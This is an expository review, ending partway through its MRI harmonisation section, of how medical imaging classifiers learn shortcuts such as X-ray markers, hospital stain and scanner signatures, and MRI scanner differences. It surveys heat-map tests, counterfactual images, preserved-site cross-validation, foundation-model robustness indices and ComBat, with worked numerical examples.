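Suppose the grid has only four cells and the network has two features. Dense lung has a weight of 2 and a strength of 0.6 in the lower left cell. Lettering has a weight of 3 and a strength of 0.8 in the upper right cell. The map shows 1.2 at the lower left, 2.4 at the upper right and 0 elsewhere. The score is the average of the four cells, 0.9, and two thirds of it comes from the lettering. Grad-CAM, a common version of this method, takes the weights from gradients, so it also works for networks with a different final step. It normally sets negative values to zero.

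### What a bright corner proves

A bright corner on a heat map is evidence that something in or near it raised the score for that one image, but it doesn't identify the cause. Each cell of a 7 × 7 map covers 32 by 32 pixels, and its features also depend on the surrounding area, so the cause could be the marker, the border or a shoulder. The colour also doesn't show the size of the effect. The software usually stretches the colours to fit each image, so the brightest spot is red even when the score hardly depends on it.

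A heat map can omit a cue that lowers the score. The coloured patches beside benign skin lesions made a model less likely to diagnose cancer, and a Grad-CAM map for cancer would leave such a patch blank. Testers therefore need a map for the diagnosis that the cue favours, made from images that contain the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) give the same advice in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, but testers can follow it only if they already have a cue in mind.

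Heat maps may also highlight conspicuous features whether or not they are informative for the task, as *Feature salience* (2026) argues from experiments with watermarks and image lightness. X-ray markers, which are white letters on a black background, are very conspicuous. A heat map that highlights a marker is a good reason to run a paired test, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped markers between COVID-19 images, but it cannot replace that test.

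### Tests with planted shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, the models judged bone maturity, and only images of children before puberty received the cue. To check that the models had learned it, the researchers added the cue to other images. They counted a model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of those images moved into the "before puberty" class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

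They compared the heat maps of both kinds of model with an ideal map that coloured only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. All the images in this comparison contained the tag.

| Method | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, normal model | Knees, model relies on tag | Knees, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
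| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they highlighted it almost as much when the model did not. On the knee X-rays, SmoothGrad maps barely differed between the two cases. A tester without a normal model for comparison could easily have raised a false alarm. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

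The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a defective model was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. A warning did not lower the rating with SmoothGrad further. The median was 2 only among people who had been warned and also used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly the model's output responds to a suspected cue, based on examples the user supplies. The models in this part of the study classified dog breeds, so the results are weak evidence of how radiologists would do with X-rays.

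Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more hopeful conclusion using a wider range of methods. They trained models to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert X-rays and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the diseased images. The test images had the same cue in the same proportion, so the AUC rose as more of the diseased images contained the cue, reaching almost 1.

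Each explanation's score was the share of the cue's pixels that fell within the 10% of pixels it ranked as most important. A random ranking would score 0.1 on average. The test used only images whose diagnosis changed when the cue was added or removed. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model relied on the cue, in line with the results of Adebayo and colleagues. SHAP, which hides different combinations of image segments and measures the effect on the model's output, scored extremely well on the tag but poorly on the vertical lines. Attri-Net scored best overall. This model first draws a map for each disease and then calculates its diagnosis from that map.

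The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found gradient methods unreliable, and Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP or Attri-Net. But Sun and colleagues could score the maps only because they knew where the cue was, and they did not test the maps with human users. Their results show that SHAP can highlight a tag that changes the diagnosis, but they don't show that someone who had never thought of tags would notice the problem. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some methods may detect unknown cues.

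### Cues without a location

Heat maps are badly suited to showing differences that affect a large part of the image, such as a blurred background, a scanner's noise, or the sharpness and contrast differences in the COVIDx collection. Suppose noise adds 0.05 to the score in each of the 49 cells of a class activation map, and a side marker adds 1 in a single cell. The marker's cell looks about 20 times as bright as the others, although the noise contributes 2.45 in total and the marker only 1. If the noise affects the score mainly through the lungs, the map is misleading, because bright lungs are what a tester hopes to see.

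Testers who look at heat maps one at a time can also miss small cues that are rare or change position from image to image. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) proposes dividing each image into meaningful segments and listing each segment's average heat-map value in a table. A tester can then compare, for example, all the side markers in a collection, wherever they appear, but only with a program that can outline the markers.

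### Comparing maps across models

OSCAR, a method from Achara and colleagues, combines the heat maps of a whole test set. It compares the model under test with a baseline trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data and with a model trained to predict the suspected attribute.

1. Make a heat map of every test image with each of the three models.
2. Divide the images into regions, such as a grid of squares, and rank the regions by their average value on each map.
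3. Take the median rank of each region over all images, which gives one ranking for each model.
4. Calculate how closely the tested model's ranking (T) agrees with the attribute model's ranking (A) after allowing for the baseline (B).

The last step is a partial correlation:

r(TA given B) = (r(TA) − r(TB) × r(AB)) / √[(1 − r(TB)²)(1 − r(AB)²)]

If r(TA) is 0.8, r(TB) is 0.5 and r(AB) is 0.4, the result is 0.76. If r(TA) is only 0.2, the result is 0, because the baseline accounts for all the agreement between the other two.

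Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on shortcuts based on sex or gender, not scanners. In the skewed CheXpert training set, 4,975 of 5,000 images of women showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 25 of 5,000 images of men. The table gives the partial correlations for models trained on such skewed data.

| Images | Label and attribute | ResNet50 network | InceptionV3 network |
|---|---|---|---|
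| Photographs of faces | Blond hair, gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Fluid, sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Brain MRI | Alzheimer's disease, sex | 0.89 | Not tested |

As the researchers made the X-ray training data more balanced, the correlation fell towards zero. A probe could still predict the patient's sex from ResNet50's features almost as well, with an AUC of 0.909 after balanced training compared with 0.924 after skewed training. OSCAR therefore responds to something closer to reliance than a probe does. Its evidence is still indirect, because two models can depend on the same region for different reasons.

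OSCAR's significance tests probably overstate significance because they shuffle the image regions as if each were independent. A 224-pixel X-ray has 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, but ResNet50's activation map has only 49 cells, so neighbouring squares largely repeat the same information. OSCAR also requires roughly aligned images and two extra models trained on suitable data, which a hospital that buys a finished product may not have.

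The method can locate a shortcut only if the shortcut is confined to part of the image. In face images, it highlighted the lower part of the face, and reducing the influence of the highlighted regions raised ResNet50's accuracy in the group with the lowest accuracy from 21% to 75%. In the X-rays, the signal was spread out, perhaps because breast tissue casts a broad shadow. The same correction raised accuracy from 26% to 30% for ResNet50 and lowered it from 35% to 33% for InceptionV3. Scanner noise would presumably be at least as hard to locate.

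### Generated counterfactuals

A counterfactual image shows how a patient's scan might have looked if one thing had been different, such as the view or the scanner. Taking a second X-ray for comparison would expose the patient to more radiation, so researchers have turned to generative models. Such a model first computes a code for everything in the image that the recorded attributes don't explain. The tester then changes one attribute, and the model redraws the image from the same code.

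Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, used this method to detect a shortcut they had created. They trained classifiers to identify fluid around the lungs on NIH X-rays, with ten strengths of association between fluid and view. At the strongest, 81% of the back-to-front (PA) images showed fluid, compared with 0.6% of the front-to-back (AP) images. They then swapped the view of each test image and counted how many diagnoses changed.

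The share rose from 11% at the weakest level to 47% at the strongest. Flipping, shifting or recolouring the images without changing the view did not produce a similar rise. A second experiment in the same paper gave 59% at the strongest level, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across repetitions, so the trend is more reliable than any single percentage.

Xing and colleagues add that the AUC on real images, which stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, would not have revealed the shortcut, but this is doubtful. On test images with the strongest association, a rule that uses only the view would have an AUC of (1 + 0.955 − 0.030)/2 = 0.96. The classifiers scored far lower, and their AUC fell as the association grew, which suggests that the test images did not fully share that association. If so, the drop in AUC alone would have been a warning. The swaps are still useful because they connect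 the problem to the view.

### When the generator changes the disease

After Xing and colleagues' generator swapped the view, separate classifiers found the requested view in 99.6% of the images but the original fluid status in only 72.6%. Some of the other 27% are mistakes by the classifiers that judged fluid, whose AUCs were 0.81 and 0.86. In others, the generator may have added or removed fluid, and a sound model should then change its diagnosis. Fluid also looks different when a patient lies down, so even a perfect swap would change real signs of disease. The rise from 11% to 47% is convincing because the same generator made the images at every level, but a change rate of 11% for a single model would be hard to interpret.

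The problem is more serious in *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which used a text-guided generator to add diseases to normal X-rays. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, though they saw no real images for comparison. Adding one disease raised four diagnostic models' scores for other diseases, which Cooke and colleagues interpret as shortcut learning. But the two readers also found an enlarged heart in many images edited to add a different disease. They found one in 35% to 50% of the images for most diseases and in 92% for fluid in the lung tissue, so a model that reported an enlarged heart in these images was often right. The enlarged hearts cannot easily explain why scores for hernia, an unrelated condition, also rose.

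Comparison with real images is the best check on a generator. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained 18 pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one of two manufacturers. They tested them on real images from the other manufacturer and on versions of the original images generated in its style. The performance changes on generated and real images had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best simple edit, sharpening. The correlation was high partly because performance fell on one manufacturer's images and rose on the other's. Agreement on the order of the changes was lower (0.49, where 1 is perfect). For mammograms, the correlation was 0.69, and performance fell less on the generated images than on the real ones. The generator was trained on images from both manufacturers, so the method cannot predict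 results for a scanner missing from its training data.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) edits the image using the classifier's explanation instead of a generator. It argues that the most useful image for an audit is one close to the original that the classifier assigns to the other diagnosis, even if it looks less realistic. Such an image can expose a weakness in the classifier, but it doesn't show what would happen if the hospital changed its scanner.

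### Explanation before use, or false assurance?

Sun and colleagues consider knowing what information a classifier relies on essential for safe use, because internal tests can miss a shortcut. They see promise in models such as Attri-Net, which computes its diagnosis directly from the map shown to the user. This removes one source of error, a mismatch between the explanation and the calculation. But a neural network generates the map, and a person still has to recognise that a bright area is a shortcut. Achara and colleagues propose that developers retrain a model until its shortcut correlation falls below a limit set in advance.

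Adebayo and colleagues doubt that current explanation methods can show that a model is free of shortcuts, and they call for a different kind of method. Their user study only partly supports the worry that heat maps give false assurance, because people who saw heat maps trusted the defective model less than people who saw none. The stronger evidence is that the maps missed the blur and coloured tags that a model had ignored. A hospital can reasonably ask a developer for heat maps, since it takes little work to use paired images to test a marker that a map highlights. But it should not accept maps without suspicious areas as evidence that a model is free of shortcuts.

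## Keeping hospitals apart in the split: pathology slides

Pathology slides carry a site signature that covers the whole image, so a heat map could hardly locate it. Before a pathologist examines a tumour under the microscope, a laboratory either freezes the tissue or fixes it in formalin and embeds it in paraffin. It then cuts thin sections and stains them, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Many laboratories also scan the slides into very large digital images.

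Freezing and formalin leave different artefacts, the dye recipe and staining time affect the colours, and each scanner has its own calibration, resolution and compression. Developers cut the scanned slide into small square tiles, and every tile shows these traces, even one that contains only tumour. A tester therefore can't crop them out, as they could a metal letter in an X-ray, but can split the data so that each hospital's slides are all used for training or all used for testing.

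### Recognising the hospital from the tumour

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied site-specific signatures in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 digital slides made from tissue contributed by hundreds of sites. They used slides from over 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. A pathologist outlined the tumour on each slide to exclude ink and other marks. A network given only tiles of the tumour identified the submitting site with an average AUC of 0.964 for squamous lung cancer and up to 0.998 for kidney cancer. Each AUC compares one site's slides with those of all the others.

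The hospitals' patient populations also differed. Among patients with breast cancer, age, ancestry and hormone receptor status varied by site, and disease stage varied by site in all six cancers. These differences explain little of the result, since a network given only the patients' clinical characteristics identified the site with an average AUC of 0.623.

The usual remedy is stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of every tile to a common standard. Howard and colleagues tested the widely used Reinhard and Macenko methods, along with two conversions to greyscale. Site recognition became somewhat less accurate, but its average AUC stayed above 0.85 for every method and every cancer. Normalisation reduced some differences in colour and brightness but had almost no effect on texture, which the researchers measured by comparing the brightness of neighbouring pixels. Greyscale weakened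 the signature most, but it probably also discards colour information that matters for diagnosis.

Howard and colleagues also created an artificial signature on slides from a single hospital. They raised the hue, saturation and brightness of 23 patients' slides by up to 5% and left 46 other patients' slides unchanged. A network picked out the altered slides with an AUC of 1.00, and the most effective normalisation lowered this only to 0.934.

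### Preserved-site cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation divides patients into groups, or folds, without regard to hospital, so most hospitals have patients in every fold. Howard and colleagues propose preserved-site cross-validation, which keeps all of a hospital's patients in the same fold.

1. Count the patients with and without the feature of interest at each hospital.
2. Divide both totals by the number of folds, k, to get the ideal count for each fold.
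3. Assign each hospital to one fold so that the actual counts come as close as possible to the ideal ones.
4. Train on all folds but one, test on the remaining fold, and repeat until each fold has served as the test set.
5. Train and test the same kind of model with an ordinary split and compare the AUCs.

For step 3, the software looks for the allocation with the smallest error:

error = Σ (N(c, f) − N(f)/k)²

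Here N(c, f) is the number of patients in fold c with label f, N(f) is the number with that label in the whole collection, and the sum covers every fold and label. Suppose six hospitals supply 180 patients, 60 of them with a certain mutation, and the tester wants three folds.

| Hospital | With mutation | Without mutation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 22 |
| B | 12 | 18 |
| C | 10 | 30 |
| D | 10 | 10 |
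| E | 8 | 22 |
| F | 2 | 18 |

The ideal fold has 20 patients with the mutation and 40 without. Pairing the hospitals alphabetically puts 40 patients without the mutation in each fold, but the numbers with it are 30, 20 and 10, so the error is 10² + 0² + 10² = 200. Pairing A with F, B with E and C with D puts 20 patients with the mutation in each fold, and the error is 0. Six hospitals can be allocated to three folds in 729 ways, so a program can try them all, but larger collections need optimisation software.

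The site-only baseline for these six hospitals is 0.65 with an ordinary split. Holding out whole hospitals for testing keeps their labels out of the training data, so the model cannot learn their mutation rates.

The method works less well if hospitals in different folds share a laboratory or scanner, because they then share part of the signature. Splitting by TCGA's site codes can also put one hospital in several folds. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), each code stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A hospital that supplied several cancers therefore has several codes, and anyone who combines cancers has to group the codes by hospital before splitting.

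Sometimes no way of dividing the hospitals balances a feature well. Howard and colleagues perfectly balanced 32 of the 58 features they studied, but seven were substantially imbalanced. All seven were in colorectal cancer, where fewer sites had contributed.

### How far the scores fell

Keeping sites apart lowered the AUC by an average of 0.069 across the 58 features, with changes for individual features ranging from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. The models could predict 56 of the features with an ordinary split, but for 20 of those they no longer did significantly better than chance when sites were kept apart.

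| Feature and cancer | Ordinary split | Sites kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion, squamous lung | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Survival without progression for three years, squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous type, colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

When sites were kept apart, models could still predict most features that pathologists can see under the microscope. The separation did not affect prediction of tumour grade in head and neck cancer, and it had little effect on distinguishing the two main types of breast cancer. Models could also still predict some molecular features, including BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer, which an earlier model had predicted successfully on external data.

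As with X-rays, a drop in performance could have a cause other than a shortcut, such as unfamiliar staining at a new laboratory. Macenko normalisation, which makes new slides look more familiar, cut the share of features that the models could no longer predict from 35.7% to 17.5%. That result fits either explanation, because normalisation also weakens the hospital signature. Chance also plays a part when a mutation is rare, and may explain AUCs as low as 0.404.

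Howard and colleagues looked for more direct evidence at the University of Chicago, the only breast cancer site where most patients had African ancestry. A model that relied on the site should wrongly assign African ancestry to Chicago's other patients. Models trained with an ordinary split made this mistake significantly more often than those trained with sites kept apart. But the comparison involved only 20 patients, three of them of European ancestry. The statistical test also treated their 2,206 tiles as independent, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

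### An index for foundation models

Many pathology classifiers now use a foundation model to convert each tile into a list of numbers, and tiles with similar lists are called neighbours. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested whether a tile's neighbours tend to share its cancer type or its medical centre. They took 2,000 tiles covering five cancers and five centres, found each tile's 50 nearest neighbours, and divided the number with the same cancer by the number from the same centre. Of the ten models tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. When a classifier based on Phikon-v2 chose the wrong cancer, the closest neighbours that led to the error came from the tile's own centre in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

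Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, expanded this into PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 tissue and disease classes from 34 centres. Its robustness index has a different formula:

index = SO/(SO + OS)

SO counts neighbours of the same class from another hospital, and OS counts neighbours of another class from the same hospital. Suppose a tumour tile from hospital A has 11 neighbours: seven tumour tiles from A, two tumour tiles from B, one normal tile from A and one normal tile from B. Only the two tumour tiles from B (SO) and the normal tile from A (OS) count, so the index is 2/3, or 0.67. The older ratio would be 9/8, because it includes the seven tumour tiles from A in both the numerator and the denominator. The benchmark adds up the counts for all tiles before dividing. An index of 1 means that all the counted neighbours share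 the tile's class but not its hospital, and 0 means that they all share its hospital but not its class.

The 20 models that Kömen and colleagues tested scored between 0.463 and 0.877 across the benchmark, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Scores vary more widely on one of the benchmark's datasets, Camelyon, which shows lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at Dutch hospitals. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) reports results for 20 pathology models and, for comparison, DINOv2-B, which was trained on everyday photographs. The table shows some of these results. The two accuracy columns show how often a tile's neighbours correctly predicted whether it contained tumour and which hospital it came from.

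| Model | Robustness index | Accuracy, tumour | Accuracy, hospital | Tiles that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.842 | 98% | 93% | 38% |
| Virchow2 | 0.806 | 99% | 96% | 31% |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.659 | 98% | 97% | 24% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.561 | 92% | 91% | 68% |
| UNI2-h | 0.515 | 99% | 99% | 13% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.375 | 98% | 99% | 14% |
| UNI | 0.108 | 98% | 100% | 10% |
| Phikon | 0.009 | 96% | 100% | 17% |

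The pathology models look similar if judged only by tumour accuracy. The last column shows a weakness of the index. It leaves out any tile whose neighbours all share both its class and its hospital, as often happens on Camelyon, so each model's index describes a different set of tiles.

Grisi and colleagues therefore propose a margin that covers every tile. They measure the average distance to the five nearest tiles of each kind, d(SO) and d(OS), and calculate

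margin = (d(OS) − d(SO))/(d(OS) + d(SO))

A negative margin means tiles of another class from the same hospital are closer. The margin ranks the models much as the index does, but it also shows how many tiles are vulnerable. Even for Virchow2, 13% of tiles had a margin of zero or less, and for Hibou-L, the worst model, 99% did.

Both measures describe what a model encodes. A classifier built on the model may not rely on the hospital, but the measures can still warn of that risk. Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on data with increasingly strong links between hospital and diagnosis. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 at the training hospitals and 0.64 to 0.85 elsewhere. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute that helped develop PathoROB, describes a classifier that confidently classified a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile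 came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue.

### Did larger pretraining help?

Models with more pretraining data have generally been more robust, but more data doesn't guarantee robustness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness among the 20 PathoROB models. BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data did best, along with models that had also learned from text reports. Model size and data diversity tend to increase together, so this comparison can't show which matters.

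There are clear exceptions. Phikon-v2 was meant to improve on Phikon but is no more robust, and DINOv2-B, which was not trained specifically for pathology, has a higher index on Camelyon than 12 of the 20 pathology models. *Contrastive fine-tuning* also cites a controlled study by Thiringer and colleagues, who scanned the same slides on different devices and found that neither model size nor the scale of pretraining reliably predicted robustness.

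Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, gave models three tiles at a time: a reference, a tile of the same tissue class from another institution, and a tile of a different class from the reference's own institution. A model was correct if it rated the same-class tile as more similar to the reference. Guessing gives 50%. On lung cancer slides from TCGA, five pathology models scored between 18% and 44%. Those with more training tiles did no better, though five models are too few to settle the question. Scores below 50% are hard to explain unless the models often matched tiles by institution rather than tissue class.

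General-purpose language models that accept images scored between 47% and 59% on the same slides. They were instructed to ignore staining, which helped somewhat. Their advantage almost disappeared on a breast cancer collection.

Robustness rankings also need independent testing. *Atlas 2* (2026) describes its models as the most robust, and Aignostics, the company behind those models, also helped develop PathoROB.

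### Raising the index, and what it cost

Two teams tried to make existing foundation models more robust without retraining them from scratch. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) adapted ten models in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, and *Contrastive fine-tuning* adapted seven with a method called SPECTRA. The table shows the average index over three PathoROB datasets for the five models both teams adapted. The starting values come from Filiot and colleagues.

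| Model | Before | Filiot and colleagues | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.909 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.906 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.907 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.836 |

SPECTRA uses a public set of slides with 46 kinds of human tissue. A laboratory stained neighbouring sections in 13 ways and scanned each on seven devices. During training, the model receives a tile with one combination of stain and scanner and has to find the same spot among 900 tiles that all share another combination. It can therefore identify the match only by the tissue. The training changes fewer than 5% of the model's weights.

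Performance fell mainly in a classification test drawn from TCGA, where scores dropped in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 percentage points in those 20. Classifiers built on four of the seven models also gave less accurate probabilities. However, the average AUC over 38 tasks from another cancer collection rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038. None of these tests measured diagnostic accuracy in a clinic. SPECTRA also used the index to decide when to stop training, so the rise in the index somewhat overstates the improvement.

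Filiot and colleagues report no overall trade-off, although a few scores fell slightly. Their preprint does not explain how they trained the models, as *Contrastive fine-tuning* points out, so other researchers can test the two released models but cannot repeat the training. Hospitals should ask specifically about the accuracy of an adapted model's probabilities, because *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* found evidence on calibration or uncertainty in only 10 of 705 studies of adapted models.

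*Contrastive fine-tuning* does not establish why the adapted models scored lower on the TCGA test. The original models may have scored too high because they recognised hospitals that had supplied particular cancers, or the adaptation may have removed useful information about the tissue. Repeating the test with no hospital in both the training and test sets would help distinguish these explanations. If the original models then lost their advantage, that advantage probably came from the site signature.

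### Real differences between hospitals

A hospital's signature can include real biological differences between patients. A cancer centre may see more advanced tumours than a community hospital, and Howard and colleagues cite evidence that breast cancer in African American women is more often high-grade and triple-negative. Removing everything that distinguishes hospitals could therefore remove signs of disease.

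This objection applies more strongly to changing the images or the model than to changing the split. Greyscale conversion discards colour for every patient, and evening out texture would be riskier still, because texture is closely tied to tumour biology. SPECTRA avoids much of the problem by comparing the same tissue under different conditions, so it doesn't directly teach the model to ignore differences between patients. But the differently stained sections are neighbouring slices with slightly different cells, so the training may still suppress some real variation.

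Preserved-site cross-validation can undervalue a model, even though it removes nothing from the images. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that it can hide a true association that exists at only one site. If most patients with a rare mutation come from one hospital, holding out that hospital leaves the model few examples to learn from, so a low score may only reflect a lack of data. In the colorectal data, one fold held more than three quarters of the patients whose microsatellite status, a genetic marker, was known. The models still predicted that marker well, but they might have missed a weaker signal.

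A tester can reduce the ambiguity by calculating the AUC separately within each held-out hospital that has enough patients of both classes. Differences between hospitals' average patients then no longer affect the score, but a tumour's grade or cell shape can still help the model rank patients at the same hospital.

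## Correcting for the scanner: brain MRI

Researchers who pool brain scans from several hospitals often adjust the data to remove scanner differences, much as stain normalisation adjusts the colours of pathology slides. They call this harmonisation. It matters more for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) than for most kinds of imaging because the brightness of an ordinary MRI scan has no fixed unit. The same piece of brain can have a value of 300 on one MRI machine and 900 on another, whereas on CT scans water has a value of about 0 and air about −1,000 on every machine.

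### Why the same brain looks different

An MRI scanner magnetises the hydrogen in the body, disturbs it with radio pulses and records the signal that comes back. In a simple sequence (a programmed series of pulses), the brightness of a tissue is roughly

S = g × ρ × (1 − e^(−TR/T1)) × e^(−TE/T2)

Here ρ is the amount of hydrogen, T1 measures how slowly the tissue recovers after a pulse, and T2 measures how slowly its signal fades. The operator chooses TR, the time between pulses, and TE, the delay before recording. The gain g depends on the receiving coil, the electronics and the software.

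Dividing the whole image by a constant can undo a difference in gain, but the other factors affect each tissue differently. Suppose T1 is 600 milliseconds for white matter and 950 milliseconds for grey matter, and everything else is equal. With a TR of 500 milliseconds, the term in brackets is 0.565 for white matter and 0.409 for grey, so white matter looks 38% brighter. With a TR of 1,000 milliseconds, the values are 0.811 and 0.651, so white matter looks only 25% brighter. T1 also lengthens in a stronger magnetic field. If it rises to 850 milliseconds for white matter and 1,350 milliseconds for grey, white matter looks 44% brighter with a TR of 500 milliseconds.

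Using the same settings on every scanner helps, but each manufacturer implements its sequences differently. Warrington, Ntata and colleagues (2023) explain in *A resource for development and comparison of multimodal brain 3 T MRI* that settings that match in name can still produce different contrast and distortion. In extreme cases, a measurement varies as much when the same person is scanned on different scanners as it does between people.

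### Does careful preprocessing remove the scanner?

Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, tested this under unusually favourable conditions. They took scans of 296 people from each of two British studies, Cam-CAN and UK Biobank, and matched the groups by age and sex. Both studies scanned volunteers without known disease on 3-tesla Siemens machines with similar settings. The researchers removed the skull from each image, evened out gradual changes in brightness, aligned the brains to a template and standardised the intensities.

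A random forest, a fairly simple classifier, still identified the study with 97.0% accuracy. When the alignment also scaled every brain to the same overall size, accuracy rose to 98.8%, possibly because resampling the image leaves its own traces. With maps showing only the estimated grey matter, accuracy ranged from 80.2% to 96.6%, depending on the software and the alignment.

Glocker and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict sex, a useful stand-in for a diagnosis because the labels are reliable. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy.

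| Training and test data | Original brain size | Brains stretched to one size |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies, sexes balanced | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| Cam-CAN 80% one sex, UK Biobank 80% the other | 85.9% | 84.8% |
| All women from Cam-CAN, all men from UK Biobank | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| Trained on Cam-CAN, tested on UK Biobank | 81.4% | 73.7% |
| Trained on UK Biobank, tested on Cam-CAN | 78.0% | 62.2% |

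Stretching the scans removes differences in brain size, a real clue to sex, so a classifier that relied on real sex differences should do worse. When sex and study coincided, its accuracy instead rose to 99.0%, almost exactly the accuracy with which the other classifier had recognised the study.

The drop in the last two rows has a different cause. Each training set came from one scanner and contained both sexes, so the scanner could not predict sex. The classifier failed because the new images differed from those it was trained on. Harmonisation is meant to solve both problems, but evidence that it solves one does not prove that it solves the other.

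### A Parkinson's classifier that can name the scanner

*Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* (Souza, Wilms and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,880 brain scans from 41 sites. A network identified the correct site for 85% of the test scans. It did equally well after histogram matching, which adjusts the range of brightness in each scan to fit a reference. Accuracy was still 54% when brightness was removed and the only input was a map of how far each part of the brain had to stretch or shrink to fit an atlas. Some of that accuracy probably reflects differences among the people scanned, because disease and age also contributed to the result.

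The same group then tested whether a network trained to detect Parkinson's disease had also learned to tell sites apart. In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification* (2024), Souza, Winder and colleagues trained the network on 1,478 of these scans and tested it on the other 402, of which it diagnosed 74% correctly. Probes trained on its frozen features identified the scanner model (out of 19) with 79% accuracy, the site with 71% and the patient's sex with 75%. The figure for sex is less impressive than it looks, because 65% of the people in the test set were men.

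This is evidence of encoding. To investigate reliance, the researchers estimated how much of the link between the true and predicted diagnosis ran through the site, as read by the probe. The path through the site had an effect of 1.50 and the direct path 1.49, so the site accounted for about half of the total. The scanner accounted for about a quarter.

These shares may be too high. One source in the collection supplied only healthy people, so the probe could predict the site partly from how healthy a brain looks. Even a network that used only real signs of Parkinson's would then seem to rely on the site. The paper does not report the network's accuracy among patients and controls from the same site, which would be better evidence.

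Another simple check is to compare the MRI model with a baseline that uses only the site each person came from. *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism* reports detecting attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from MRI with 67.4% accuracy, while the site-only baseline reached 66.0%. For autism, the figures were 64.3% and 55.0%. The paper calls both MRI results much higher than the baseline, but this is true only for autism.

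### How ComBat works

ComBat, the most widely used harmonisation method, was first developed for genetic data. It usually corrects measurements taken from the scans, such as the thickness of the cortex in each region, and not the images themselves. *Disrupted Brain Hierarchical Organization in Alzheimer’s Disease Progression* gives its model for one measurement y of one person:

y = α + Xβ + γ + δε

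The average is α, and Xβ is the expected effect of the person's age, sex and diagnosis. Each scanner has its own shift γ and scale δ, and ε is the person's remaining deviation. The software estimates these values.

1. Fit a regression to everyone's measurements, with terms for age, sex, diagnosis and scanner.
2. Subtract α and Xβ. For each scanner, the average of what is left gives the shift, and its spread gives the scale.
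3. Pull each scanner's estimates for a single region towards that scanner's typical values across all regions. The pull is stronger when few people were scanned there. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes estimation.
4. Remove the shift, divide by the scale and add the biological part back:

y* = α + Xβ + (y − α − Xβ − γ)/δ

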